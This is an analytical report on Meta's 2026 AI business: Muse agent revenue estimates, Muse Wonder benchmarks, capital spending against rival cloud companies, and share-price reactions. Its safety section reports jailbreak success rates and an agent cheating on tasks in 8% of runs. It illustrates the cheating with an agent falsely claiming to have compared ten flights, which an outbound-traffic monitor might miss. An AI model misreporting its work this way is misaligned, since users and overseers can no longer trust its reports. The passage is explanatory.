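The table shows what Muse might earn in a year, in billions of dollars, if a quarter of the people who set it up make one $200 purchase a month through it, Meta charges shops a 3% fee, and 5% of people subscribe at $20 a month. Meta has not announced a fee, and the purchase and subscription rates are guesses.

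| People who have set up Muse | Purchases | Fees at 3% | Subscriptions | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 6 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 100 million | 60 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 1 billion | 600 | 18 | 12 | 30 |

At today's size, the total is $75 million a quarter, which is about 0.1% of Meta's revenue and would pay for less than five hours of its capital expenditures. A 10% fee would raise the yearly total from $0.30 billion to $0.72 billion, which is still tiny for Meta. The total in the last row is large enough to matter, but it assumes that a billion people worldwide would spend as much as early users in North America.

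Costs could easily exceed this income. If 2.5 million people each gave Muse one task a day at $2.71 per task, computing would cost about $2.5 billion a year, against revenue of $0.3 billion. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it would cost about $250 million, leaving a profit of around $50 million before staff and model training costs. In this example, whether Muse makes money depends on meeting the efficiency target. Growth alone would not help, because costs would rise along with revenue.

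The illustration above yields $30 a year for each person who has set up Muse, and Zuckerberg expects much more. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that he expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. Translated accounts of the call leave some doubt about what he was counting, since he added that his figure referred to revenue from Muse users across all of Meta's apps. For a 3% fee alone to bring in $300 per user, the average user would have to buy $10,000 of goods and travel a year through the agent.

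Fees could also replace advertising revenue that Meta already earns. Suppose shops spend 10% of the value of each sale on Meta ads. The $6 billion of purchases in the table's first row would have brought Meta $600 million if its ads had produced all of them, compared with $180 million in fees. Meta would lose money overall if more than 30% of the purchases replaced sales from Meta ads. It would gain if most of them replaced sales through Google or Amazon.

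Charging shops creates a conflict of interest too. A user wants the best shoes for the money, while Meta earns more if the agent picks a shop that pays the fee. Meta could reduce the conflict by charging every shop the same rate, but it could not charge shops that refuse to take part. Some may refuse because customers who use an agent don't see the ads and extra offers on the shop's own site. Analysts asked about this friction on the October call. Meta has joined other companies in launching an open standard for how agents deal with businesses.

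东方财富网 reports that Meta's AI business may begin to add revenue in 2027, and that Zuckerberg thinks Muse could be highly profitable within several years. Until then, Meta has to fund the AI business with advertising revenue.

### Whether Muse Wonder is Meta's first frontier model

Muse Wonder comes in two versions. The standard one is available to developers through Meta's API and in Muse Code, its programming tool. Muse Wonder Full is only for paying Muse Code subscribers. *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026), an AI-written French summary from Le Fil IA, lists the subscription price as $50 or $200 a month. Both versions accept text, images, video and audio, produce text, and can handle about a million tokens at once. They run only in Meta's cloud.

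The standard version costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, three to five times as much as Muse Spark 1.3. According to the release post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta trained both models at Prometheus, its new data centre in Ohio. So part of Meta's capital spending has already produced a working model.

The best independent evidence on how close Muse Wonder is to the frontier comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one Intelligence Index. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56, the same as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher.

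The table shows that result alongside two from Meta's own comparison, as reported by Le Fil IA. The version tested is in brackets.

| Test | Meta | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 56 (Wonder Full) | 58 | 53 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, software engineering | 79.0 (Wonder Full) | 74.2 | 74.1 |
| ProgramBench, programming | 50.0 (Wonder) | 70.5 | – |

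Muse Wonder Full led on 6 of the 14 rows in Meta's comparison. The standard version scored 85.6 on MemoryBench, the best of five models, which is relevant to an agent that has to remember its user's preferences. But it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 20 points on ProgramBench.

Judging by these results, Muse Wonder Full was a frontier model when it came out. The case for the standard version is weaker, because the index score belongs to Muse Wonder Full and the standard version's own results are uneven. This matters commercially because developers can build only the standard version into their products.

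The word "first" is open to dispute, because The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* gave Muse Spark the same title in April. Meta's Llama 4 models had scored 18 and 13 on the Artificial Analysis index when they appeared in 2025, and Artificial Analysis said Muse Spark had closed the gap to the frontier in a single release. Meta itself said only that the model significantly narrowed the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026).

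Muse Spark's weakness was agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, it scored 1,427, compared with 1,676 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The scale works like chess ratings, so the 249-point gap means judges would prefer GPT-5.4's work about four times in five. Meta's largest improvement therefore seems to have come in April, and Muse Wonder then caught up in agentic work, which Muse depends on.

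Meta's release post compares Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3, which had come out less than six weeks earlier. Researchers tested both models on tasks like those they had emphasised late in training and on tasks they had not trained the models for. They ran the tests at several levels of reasoning effort, which is how much computing a model may use before it answers. Given its scores on the familiar tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the unfamiliar ones than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted. Meta credits the larger base model, which is the model as it was before this later training.

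The finding addresses the suspicion that companies train their models to do well on popular tests. If Muse Wonder had only learned the tests, its scores on unfamiliar tasks should have lagged. But Meta chose which tasks to count as unfamiliar, and some of them may resemble the training tasks. The comparison is also only with Meta's earlier model, so it doesn't show whether Muse Wonder handles new tasks better than its competitors.

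Muse Wonder had done little for the Muse agent by the time Meta reported its results. Meta's post of 12 October said the model would "soon" power parts of Muse, starting with subscribers. Nine days later Zuckerberg said the model was improving Muse's answers, use and retention, but he gave no figures. Nearly all of Muse's first 10 million users must have signed up while it ran on Muse Spark, so its early popularity is not evidence of demand for a frontier model. Meta AI, the company's chatbot, provides better evidence. Zuckerberg said time spent per person on it had doubled since the new models began to arrive in April, but Meta earns little directly from the chatbot.

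Meta also hopes to earn money by selling its models to other companies. Zuckerberg reasons that training a model is a large fixed cost, so Meta should sell as much use of it as possible at a high margin. If a model cost $3 billion to train and half of each dollar of sales were left after running costs, Meta would need $6 billion in sales to recover the training cost. It would have little time to do so, because a larger model is already in development, according to Zuckerberg, and competitors release new ones every few months. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements in the week Muse Spark 1.3 came out. By mid-November OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had Gemini 4 Neon, so a ranking from October is already out of date.

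### The evidence on safety

Meta tested Muse Spark for several catastrophic risks before releasing it in April. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers assistance with chemical and biological weapons, assistance with cyberattacks, and loss of control, where an AI acts against its operators' wishes and they can't readily stop it. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was acceptable for using the model in Meta AI.

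That conclusion concerned a chatbot. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, outside developers could connect the next version to their own tools. The risks change when a model can act through other software, so Meta tested again for the same kinds of risk.

For Muse Wonder, Meta published a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta also described safeguards for agents that act on a person's behalf. Meta says the model asks for clarification when needed and checks with the user before important actions. An agent with access to someone's email and money should do both, but this can conflict with another of Meta's goals, because Meta also trained the model to keep going and try other approaches when something blocks it. A persistent agent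 has to recognise when a refusal from a website or the Sentinel is a limit it should respect.

The independent scores that Chen reported measure Muse Wonder's capabilities, not its safety. The security company Gray Swan runs many competing models through the same private safety tests and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In one test, single attempts to trick a model into helping with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. In another, Gemini 4 Neon, working as an agent, cheated on ordinary tasks in 8% of runs.

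The cheating rate is the more relevant measure for Muse. If an agent with a similar rate handled 2.5 million tasks a day, it would cheat on 200,000 of them, perhaps by reporting that it had compared ten flights when it had looked at two. The Sentinel might not catch this, because it checks what Muse sends to the internet, and a false report to the user may not involve a forbidden request. Meta gives users a record of everything Muse has done, but most people delegate a task because they don't want to check each step.

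## Comparing Meta with other large AI spenders

Meta's largest competitors in AI are also building data centres quickly, but three of them, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet, rent much of their capacity to customers through large cloud businesses. Meta has mainly used its capacity to improve its own apps and advertising. It also spends a larger share of its revenue on capital expenditures than any of the three. In the third quarter of 2026, that share was 54%, up from 38% a year earlier.

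### Spending relative to revenue and cash

The table covers the quarter ended September 2026, except for the last two rows, which cover the four quarters to that date. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Alphabet's spending and cash flow come from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and its revenue comes from *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026). Microsoft's revenue comes from its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*, and its spending comes from *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (格隆汇, 2026). Amazon's revenue and cash flow come from Amazon (2026), and its quarterly spending comes from *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026).

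| | Meta | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 64.6 | 127.6 | 92.3 | 201.9 |
| Capital expenditures | 34.9 | 51.4 | 39.4 | 75.9 |
| Share of revenue | 54% | 40% | 43% | 38% |
| Share of operating cash flow | 106% | 121% | – | – |
| Free cash flow | −2.1 | −9.1 | – | – |
| Share of operating cash flow, four quarters | 81% | 89% | – | 125% |
| Free cash flow, four quarters | 25.1 | 19.7 | – | −42.4 |

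Meta spends the most relative to revenue but not relative to operating cash flow. Its operating cash flow was 51% of revenue in the quarter, compared with 33% at Alphabet, so it can afford to invest more of each dollar of sales. Over the last four quarters, Meta and Alphabet covered their capital expenditures with operating cash flow, while Amazon fell $42.4 billion short.

The table omits Microsoft's operating cash flow, but its free cash flow was probably positive. Microsoft's net income of $36.6 billion nearly covered its capital expenditures even before adding back depreciation.

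Alphabet's free cash flow makes its quarter look worse than it was. Changes in working capital used $17.4 billion of cash, according to Rijo. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8.4 billion. Part of the $17.4 billion went into inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Alphabet has not explained the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and may be stocking up for those sales.

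Amazon's low ratio of capital expenditures to revenue is also misleading, because most of its sales are retail, while most of its capital expenditures go to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Amazon's capital expenditures for the quarter were 165% of AWS revenue. Some of the money also goes to robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

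Meta's spending rose 80% over the year, more slowly than Alphabet's, which rose 114%, and Microsoft's, which more than doubled. Meta spends a larger share of its revenue mainly because its share was already high a year earlier. Alphabet's share was only 23% then and has since risen by 17 percentage points, about as much as Meta's.

### How the definitions differ

The four companies count leases differently in their capital expenditures. If each signed a ten-year finance lease on a $1 billion data centre, Meta's capital expenditures would rise by a total of $1 billion over the ten years, as it repaid the principal. Alphabet's and Amazon's would not rise, because they count only purchases of property and equipment. When Amazon calculates free cash flow, it also subtracts from those purchases what it receives from equipment sales and incentives.

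Microsoft publishes two spending figures. The table uses the $39.4 billion in cash it paid for property and equipment, which excludes the lease. The broader figure, $45.2 billion, includes finance leases and would rise by about $1 billion as soon as the lease began. This broader figure is 49% of Microsoft's revenue, compared with 54% for Meta. Meta's figure includes lease principal, but removing it would lower the percentage by only about one point, assuming the amount was similar to the $0.55 billion Meta paid in the third quarter of 2025.

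None of these figures includes contracts for later years. Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than Meta's $825 billion, but at third-quarter rates it equals about two years of Alphabet's revenue, while Meta's total equals more than three years of its own. The two totals may not include the same kinds of contract, so the comparison is rough.

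Unlike Meta, Microsoft also discloses how much of its spending goes on short-lived assets. 陆 (2026) reported in *微软最新财报出炉* that these assets, mainly processors, made up about three-quarters of the $45.2 billion. If equipment also made up three-quarters of Meta's 2026 purchases, rather than the 60% assumed earlier, annual depreciation on $140 billion of spending would eventually be about $20.5 billion instead of $17.5 billion.

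### What cloud customers pay

A cloud company buys servers and charges other businesses to use them. Suppose it spends $10 billion on servers that last five and a half years and rents them out for $4 billion a year. Depreciation costs $1.8 billion a year, and electricity and staff cost another $1 billion, which leaves a profit of $1.2 billion. Investors can see the rent in its accounts, though mixed with rent from older servers.

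If Meta used the same servers to choose ads, its revenue might also rise by $4 billion, but its accounts would show that increase only as part of total advertising growth.

The table compares the three cloud businesses with Meta's Family of Apps, whose profit excludes the legal settlement. The Azure figures come from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars.

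| | Revenue | Growth | Increase in revenue | Operating income | Increase in operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39% | 13.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 10.8 | – | – |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 15.6 | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| Meta's Family of Apps | 64.2 | 26% | 13.4 | 27.0 | 2.0 |

Cloud companies also report the value of contracts customers have signed for future services. This came to $578 billion at AWS, about three years of revenue at its current rate, and $677 billion across Microsoft's commercial products. Meta has nothing similar, since most advertisers can stop spending at any time. Its $825 billion of commitments is money it will owe to others.

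### What each company discloses about AI revenue

The cloud figures are better evidence than anything Meta publishes, but they don't separate AI from the ordinary storage, databases and computing that AWS and Azure also sell. 格隆汇 reported that this was the first quarter in which Microsoft gave Azure's revenue in dollars rather than only its growth rate. Microsoft's larger "Microsoft Cloud" figure of $63.9 billion includes office software subscriptions.

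The companies mostly publish growth rates for AI itself, without the underlying amounts. Amazon said Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock, its service for using AI models, was nearly seven times what it was a year earlier. It did not give the amount, though 鲍 reports that Amazon calls Bedrock a multibillion-dollar business. Microsoft said daily use of its Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold. Alphabet said sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to cloud growth, but a customer who buys a system one quarter may not buy another the next.

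Meta's percentage gains in conversions have the same weakness. They are also a less direct measure of revenue than the sevenfold rise in spending on Bedrock, which is money customers pay for AI.

### Whether Meta sells computing or models

Meta now sells access to its models on a small scale. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1, its first paid model for developers, at about a quarter of what leading competitors charged (Bonggolto, 2026, *Meta thinks its newer, cheaper AI is the best way*). Muse Wonder followed in October at much higher prices. In November Meta added Muse Ember, a cheap model for repetitive agent tasks. EconoTimes' *Meta Prices Muse Ember at $0.10 Per Million Input Tokens* (2026) lists its basic rates as $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Both are a fortieth of Muse Wonder's prices, so Meta would need 40 times the usage to earn the same revenue.

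Meta doesn't report revenue from these sales, but the third-quarter amount must be part of its apps' $1.10 billion in non-advertising revenue. Developers could first pay for Muse models that quarter, yet non-advertising revenue grew by only about $90 million from the second quarter, which is what Google Cloud brings in every seven hours or so.

Renting out computing capacity was still only a plan in July. According to The News International's *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 1 July that Meta was building a cloud business to sell spare capacity, but that the strategy could change. Shares in the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius fell by more than 10% that day, because Meta is a large customer of theirs and might become a competitor. On 9 July, Dina (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg* that Meta's chief executive had confirmed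 the company was exploring the idea. If Meta had rented out any capacity by September, the income would be included in the same $1.10 billion.

Fortune (2026) reported that Zuckerberg told analysts in July he expected "a significantly higher margin on selling intelligence" than on selling computing directly. That is plausible if Meta's models are good enough to sell at a high price. But a company that charges a quarter of its competitors' prices gives up much of that margin, at least while it is attracting customers.

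### Are Meta's returns harder to verify?

Critics have pointed out this difference for at least a year. *Meta's higher spending in pursuit of AI payoff shakes investors*, a Briefly article about the October 2025 call, noted that Meta lacked the cloud business of Microsoft or Google but that Zuckerberg was not worried about building too much. Because Meta has no customers waiting for the capacity, outsiders have no contracts that show demand in advance and no rental income to compare with the cost of the servers, so they depend on Meta's own account of what the servers achieved.

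Meta says it doesn't need outside customers for its computing because better models increase its advertising revenue. When an analyst asked in October 2025 about returns, finance chief Susan Li pointed to strong growth in value-weighted conversions, according to Finviz's *Meta's Q3 Earnings Call*. This measure counts a $100 purchase more heavily than a $10 one.

The reply is partly persuasive. Advertisers are outside customers too, and they pay more in an auction only if they expect to gain from it. Meta can also apply an improvement to billions of users without a sales team, and it keeps the whole gain rather than sharing it with a company that rents its servers. Revenue from its apps grew by $13.4 billion over the year, slightly more than AWS's did, while its capital expenditures were less than half of Amazon's.

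Meta's case is much weaker on profit. AWS kept 49 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as operating income, and Google Cloud kept 48. Meta's Family of Apps kept 15 cents, even excluding the settlement. Part of the difference comes from accounting. Family of Apps bears most of the cost of developing Meta's frontier models, while Alphabet has usually reported the cost of developing its general AI models outside its cloud segment, which raises Google Cloud's reported profit. Still, investors have reason to ask for more than revenue growth.

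Cloud revenue isn't perfect proof of a return either. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Both AI companies are large cloud customers that rely on investors' money, and if that money ran short, the cloud companies would lose some of their revenue. In its release, Amazon also lists Meta among the customers that signed new AWS agreements, so some of the spending whose return is in doubt at Meta counts as evidence of demand at Amazon.

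Alphabet and Microsoft also use part of their capacity for their own products, such as Google Search and Copilot, and the return on that part is as hard to assess as Meta's. Overall, outsiders can check more of the return at those two companies than at Meta, where they can check almost none of it.

Renting out some capacity would help investors only a little. If Meta rented out 5% of its servers, investors would learn what other companies would pay for the rest, but not whether Meta earned more by keeping them. Recent results suggest that other companies would pay well. Microsoft says demand still exceeds its supply, and Amazon says customers take new capacity almost as fast as it can install it.

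### The industry total

Analysts expected technology companies to spend $790 billion on capital expenditures in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from $404 billion in 2025, according to the S&P Global note that Gerut quotes. Growth would therefore slow from 96% in 2026 to 52% in 2027, although the dollar increase would be slightly larger.

Gerut does not name the companies behind these totals. The four largest spenders' own plans make up most of the 2026 figure if it includes them all:

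- Amazon plans about $220 billion.
- Alphabet plans roughly $195–205 billion, based on its spending so far and the $63–73 billion that Rijo calculates for the fourth quarter.
- Microsoft expects about $170 billion, apparently for the calendar year.
- Meta's guidance has a midpoint of $140 billion.

Together these come to about $730 billion, or 92% of the forecast. The remaining $60 billion could come from smaller cloud companies, or analysts may define spending more broadly than the companies do.

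Meta accounts for about 18% of the total in both 2025 and 2026, so its spending is growing roughly as fast as the industry's. Its share of the computing is probably larger, because servers it rents from Amazon or CoreWeave count toward those companies' capital expenditures. If Meta kept its 18% share in 2027, it would spend about $213 billion, close to the annual rate that its fourth-quarter guidance implies.

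The S&P note came out before any of the four companies reported, but their results gave analysts little reason to expect less spending. Amazon kept its spending plan for 2026 and said the amount would increase significantly in 2027. Microsoft's cash spending was 14% below forecasts, but the company blamed late deliveries of outside capacity, which postpone spending rather than cancel it. It expected to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter. The $1.2 trillion figure for 2027 also matched a Morgan Stanley forecast for cloud spending worldwide, which Yicai had reported in September.

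## Reading the share price and the forecasts

Phillips (2026) reported in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta's shares fell 7% on 22 October, the day after its results. The company lost about $125 billion in market value, three and a half times its capital expenditures for the quarter. The shares had risen the evening before, and news outlets disagreed about whether Meta's earnings had beaten or missed analysts' forecasts.

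### A beat and a miss

News reports usually compare a company's results with the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts. Several firms compile such averages, each from a different group of analysts. The choice of firm hardly mattered for revenue, because Meta's $64.60 billion was 2% above both the consensus Veiga gave ($63.34 billion) and the one Xinhua gave ($63.37 billion).

Whether Meta beat the forecast for earnings per share depended on whether the settlement charge was counted. Patton (2026), in *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*, compared earnings of $7.40 without the charge with a consensus of $5.46, a beat of 36%. On the Korean news site iNews24, 정 (2026), in *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*, compared the reported $3.83 with a consensus of $5.75, a miss of 33%.

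Both comparisons are probably misleading, because some analysts seem to have subtracted the charge from their forecasts while others left it out. Suppose ten analysts all expect Meta to earn $7.20 a share before the charge, which came to $3.57 a share. The average forecast is $5.42 if five of them subtract the charge and $5.77 if only four do. These averages are very close to the two published ones, even though all ten analysts expect the same earnings before the charge.

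The $7.20 is an assumption, so the match is not proof. But a mixture would explain why both published averages fall well between $3.83 and $7.40, and why the analysts differed so much on earnings when they agreed almost exactly on revenue. Those who subtracted the charge had to guess its size, since Meta first reported the $9.89 billion with its results.

A forecast that includes the charge should be compared with earnings of $3.83 a share, and one that excludes it with $7.40. The profit forecast that The Straits Times used works out at about $7.50 a share and apparently excludes the charge. Earnings of $7.40 narrowly missed that forecast and slightly beat the $7.20 in the example, so Meta's underlying earnings were probably close to what analysts expected.

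### From a gain to a 7% loss

Meta's shares closed at about $697 on 21 October, up 0.5%. The company released its results after the market closed and began its call at 4:30 p.m. Eastern time. Veiga's report, from 6:04 p.m., put the after-hours gain at 2.9%. Euronews reported about 5%, 정 6.7%, and The Straits Times as much as 7%. These figures can all be right, because after-hours prices can change quickly on a few trades.

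On the call, Meta gave early figures for Muse, Zuckerberg admitted that the benefit of the newest models was hard to quantify, and Susan Li warned of further legal costs. Meta also said it expected to "continue investing aggressively", according to Phillips, but gave no spending figure for 2027.

By 8:56 the next morning, before the exchange opened, the shares were down 3% at $677.20, according to *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026). Moadel also mentions a filing dated 22 October that showed much larger commitments for computing power and data centre leases than in July. Investors had probably not seen the filing when the shares rose the evening before, so the $825 billion total is a plausible reason for the reversal.

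Investors may also have worried about Meta's forecast of total expenses for 2026, which rose from $165–169 billion in July to $175–179 billion. The $10 billion increase almost exactly matches the settlement charge, so Meta had not raised its forecast of ordinary running costs. But the new range still implies costs of about $50 billion in the fourth quarter. At the midpoint of Meta's revenue guidance, that would leave an operating margin of 33%, down from 35% in the third quarter excluding the settlement.

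The shares kept falling during the day. The Associated Press reported a 5.4% loss during trading, according to EconoTimes. The shares closed down 7%, near $649, which turned a 5.7% gain for the year into a loss of nearly 2%.

Other technology shares fell as well. Prices published with StockStory's *Why Meta (META) shares are getting obliterated today* (2026) show Meta down 6.2%, Amazon down 4.1%, Nvidia down 3.9% and AMD down 7.6%. If Meta would have fallen about 4% anyway, like Amazon and Nvidia, only about two percentage points of its loss were specific to the company. That estimate may be too low, because Meta's news could have pushed the other shares down.

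The fall in chip shares may reflect doubt that AI companies could keep paying for so much equipment. Investors who doubted only Meta's returns would have had little reason to sell shares in Nvidia and AMD, which supply Meta with chips and should benefit from its higher spending. Investors were already nervous. The Nasdaq index had fallen 4.5% in the week to 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Earnings Put AI Spending Under Scrutiny After Tech Stock Slide* (2026).

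Moadel argues that the selling hit Meta hardest because it has no cloud customers to share the cost of its data centres. Microsoft's fall of only 0.4% that morning fits this explanation, but Amazon's later fall of 4.1% does not, because Amazon runs the largest cloud business of the group.

### The falls after the two previous reports

Meta's shares had also fallen after its April and July results. The April figures come from the Miami Herald's *JPMorgan downgrades Meta stock* (2026). The July forecasts come from Ortutay's *Meta shares drop as Q2 profit declines due to legal expenses* (2026), and the July fall in the share price from The News International's *Mark Zuckerberg's AI vision fails to lift Meta* (2026).

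| | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue compared with consensus | Above | 1% above | 2% above |
| Earnings per share compared with consensus | Above | 14% below | Disputed |
| Midpoint of next quarter's revenue guidance compared with consensus | – | 1% below | 1% above |
| Rise in midpoint of 2026 capital expenditure forecast | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Fall in share price | Over 10% | Nearly 8% | 7% |

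July's earnings miss also came from unusual charges. Meta earned $6.18 a share against a consensus of $7.19. Without that quarter's legal charges and severance, it would have earned roughly $7.30–7.60, depending on how much of them was tax-deductible. The News International gives the July consensus as $7.14, which is what Meta had earned a year earlier, so the article may have confused the two numbers.

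The shares fell all three times, whether earnings were above or below the consensus and whether the revenue guidance was strong or weak. Meta raised its spending forecast each time, and the largest increase came before the largest fall. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they make spending a better explanation for the falls than earnings.

However, the increases in the 2026 forecast are too small to explain the losses by themselves. In October the midpoint rose by $2.5 billion, and Meta lost about 50 times that in market value. Investors were probably also revising their expectations for 2027 and later, when Meta's commitments fall due.

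### Why analysts disagree

JPMorgan's Doug Anmuth had been one of Meta's strongest supporters on Wall Street. On 30 April he lowered his rating from "overweight", a recommendation to hold more of the stock than usual, to "neutral". He also cut his price target, the price he expected the shares to reach, from $825 to $725. He thought it unclear how Meta would profit from AI outside advertising and warned that free cash flow could be minus $24 billion by 2027, according to Barchart (2026).

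Nicolas Cote-Colisson of HSBC was more optimistic after the July results. He still recommended buying the shares, although he cut his price target from $905 to $830 (Young and the Invested, 2026). He raised his capital expenditure forecasts to $176 billion for 2027 and $185 billion for 2028. He forecast free cash flow of about minus $1 billion in both 2026 and 2027, according to another Barchart article (2026).

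Both analysts set these targets before the October results. Anmuth's was still 12% above the closing price on 22 October, and Cote-Colisson's was 28% above it.

The forecasts differ most on cash in 2027. Meta would need operating cash flow of $175 billion to spend $176 billion and fall only $1 billion short. That is 32% more than in the last four quarters, and operating cash flow has barely grown during 2026. If Meta instead spent at the $217 billion annual rate implied by its fourth-quarter guidance, the same operating cash flow would leave it $42 billion short, a much larger shortfall than even Anmuth warned of.

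Anmuth based his target on a forecast that Meta would earn $34.01 a share in 2027, and valued the shares at about 21 times that amount. Excluding the settlement, four quarters like the third would produce earnings of $29.60 a share, so his forecast requires growth of 15%.

The table shows how much a valuation made this way would change under different assumptions about 2027. It is based on an assumed tax rate of 17%, 2.57 billion shares and revenue of $311 billion, which would repeat 2026's expected increase of $55 billion. The Muse rows use the revenue from the earlier illustration, with half of it counted as profit.

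| Change in assumption | Change in value per share |
|---|---|
| Operating margin one percentage point higher | +$21 |
| Capital expenditures of $217 billion instead of $176 billion, once everything is in use | −$35 |
| 100 million people set up Muse | +$10 |
| 1 billion people set up Muse | +$102 |

The operating margin matters because it has already fallen from 41% in the first quarter to a corrected 35% in the third, a difference worth about $126 a share. On these assumptions, Anmuth's forecast of $34.01 would require a margin of about 34%, slightly more than Meta's guidance implies for the fourth quarter.

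Another $41 billion of capital expenditures would lower this valuation by only 5%, but it would immediately reduce free cash flow by the full $41 billion. An analyst who values Meta on next year's earnings can therefore be much less worried about the spending than one who looks at free cash flow.

Muse makes little difference to the valuation unless it reaches far more people than it has so far, and distrust of Meta could be an obstacle. In July, Minda Smiley of the research firm Emarketer told the Associated Press that claims about harm to children could make it harder for Meta to build credibility in AI, where she considered it "already a laggard". Meta has since released Muse and Muse Wonder, which weaken the claim that it lags, but an agent that handles people's email and money still depends heavily on trust.

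### The wider fall in AI shares

Meta's shares fell 8% between the results and 24 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Free Cash Flow Turns Negative as the Muse AI Bet Mounts* (2026). Two days later Meta priced its share offering at $625, about 10% below the share price before the results. Companies usually sell large blocks of shares at a small discount to attract buyers, so the 10% gap slightly overstates how much investors had lowered their valuation of Meta.

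AI shares fell across the market in November and early December. Meta published no quarterly results in those weeks, so investors learned little new about its advertising growth or cash flow. News about the company mostly concerned its ownership and funding, including the lawsuit over its non-voting Class C stock and the defeat of California's billionaire tax.

Comparing Meta with similar companies over the same days is one way to separate such news from a general fall. If Meta lost 15% in a month when those companies lost 12%, only about three percentage points would need an explanation specific to Meta. The comparison works poorly for news that affects the whole group, such as doubts about whether lenders will keep financing data centres.

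A general fall in share prices can still harm Meta, because it plans to sell up to $60 billion of Class C stock from 2027. At 20% below the October offering price, Meta would have to issue 240 million shares instead of 192 million to raise the full $60 billion, and existing shareholders would have a smaller claim on any earnings from the new data centres.

Phillips similarly argues that the industry-wide AI boom depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it. So a falling share price can help cause the trouble investors fear, even if the original plan was sound.

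### What a share price can show

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, how likely they think that is and what return they want for taking the risk. Suppose they believe Meta's shares will be worth $900 if its AI spending succeeds and $500 if it fails. If they think both outcomes are equally likely, they will pay $700. If bad news lowers their estimate of the chance of success to 38%, they will pay about $650, which is 7% less, though they still think success is quite possible.

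The same fall could happen without any change in what investors expect Meta to earn. Suppose each share will bring its owner $28 next year and 5% more every year after that. Investors who want a return of 9% a year will pay $28 ÷ (0.09 − 0.05), or $700. If they want 9.3% instead, they will pay $651. They might want a higher return because Meta has become riskier. 中新经纬's *Meta人工智能支出导致自由现金流为负，股价暴跌近7%* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, describes growing concern about Meta's credit standing. Bond prices would be a better test of that concern than the share price, since bondholders care mainly about whether Meta can repay them.

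Investors also can't price in how much revenue AI added to advertising or what Muse costs to run, because nobody outside Meta knows. Much of the equipment in Meta's 2026 budget will still be in use in 2031, so its full return isn't known yet either. Investors' judgement combines many informed opinions, but it relies on the same incomplete accounts as everyone else's.

The share price can also change quickly. Cote-Colisson's July target was 42% above the market price, which implies a share price of about $585 before the July results and about $540 after them. By 21 October the shares had risen by nearly 30%, although Meta had not lowered its spending forecast.
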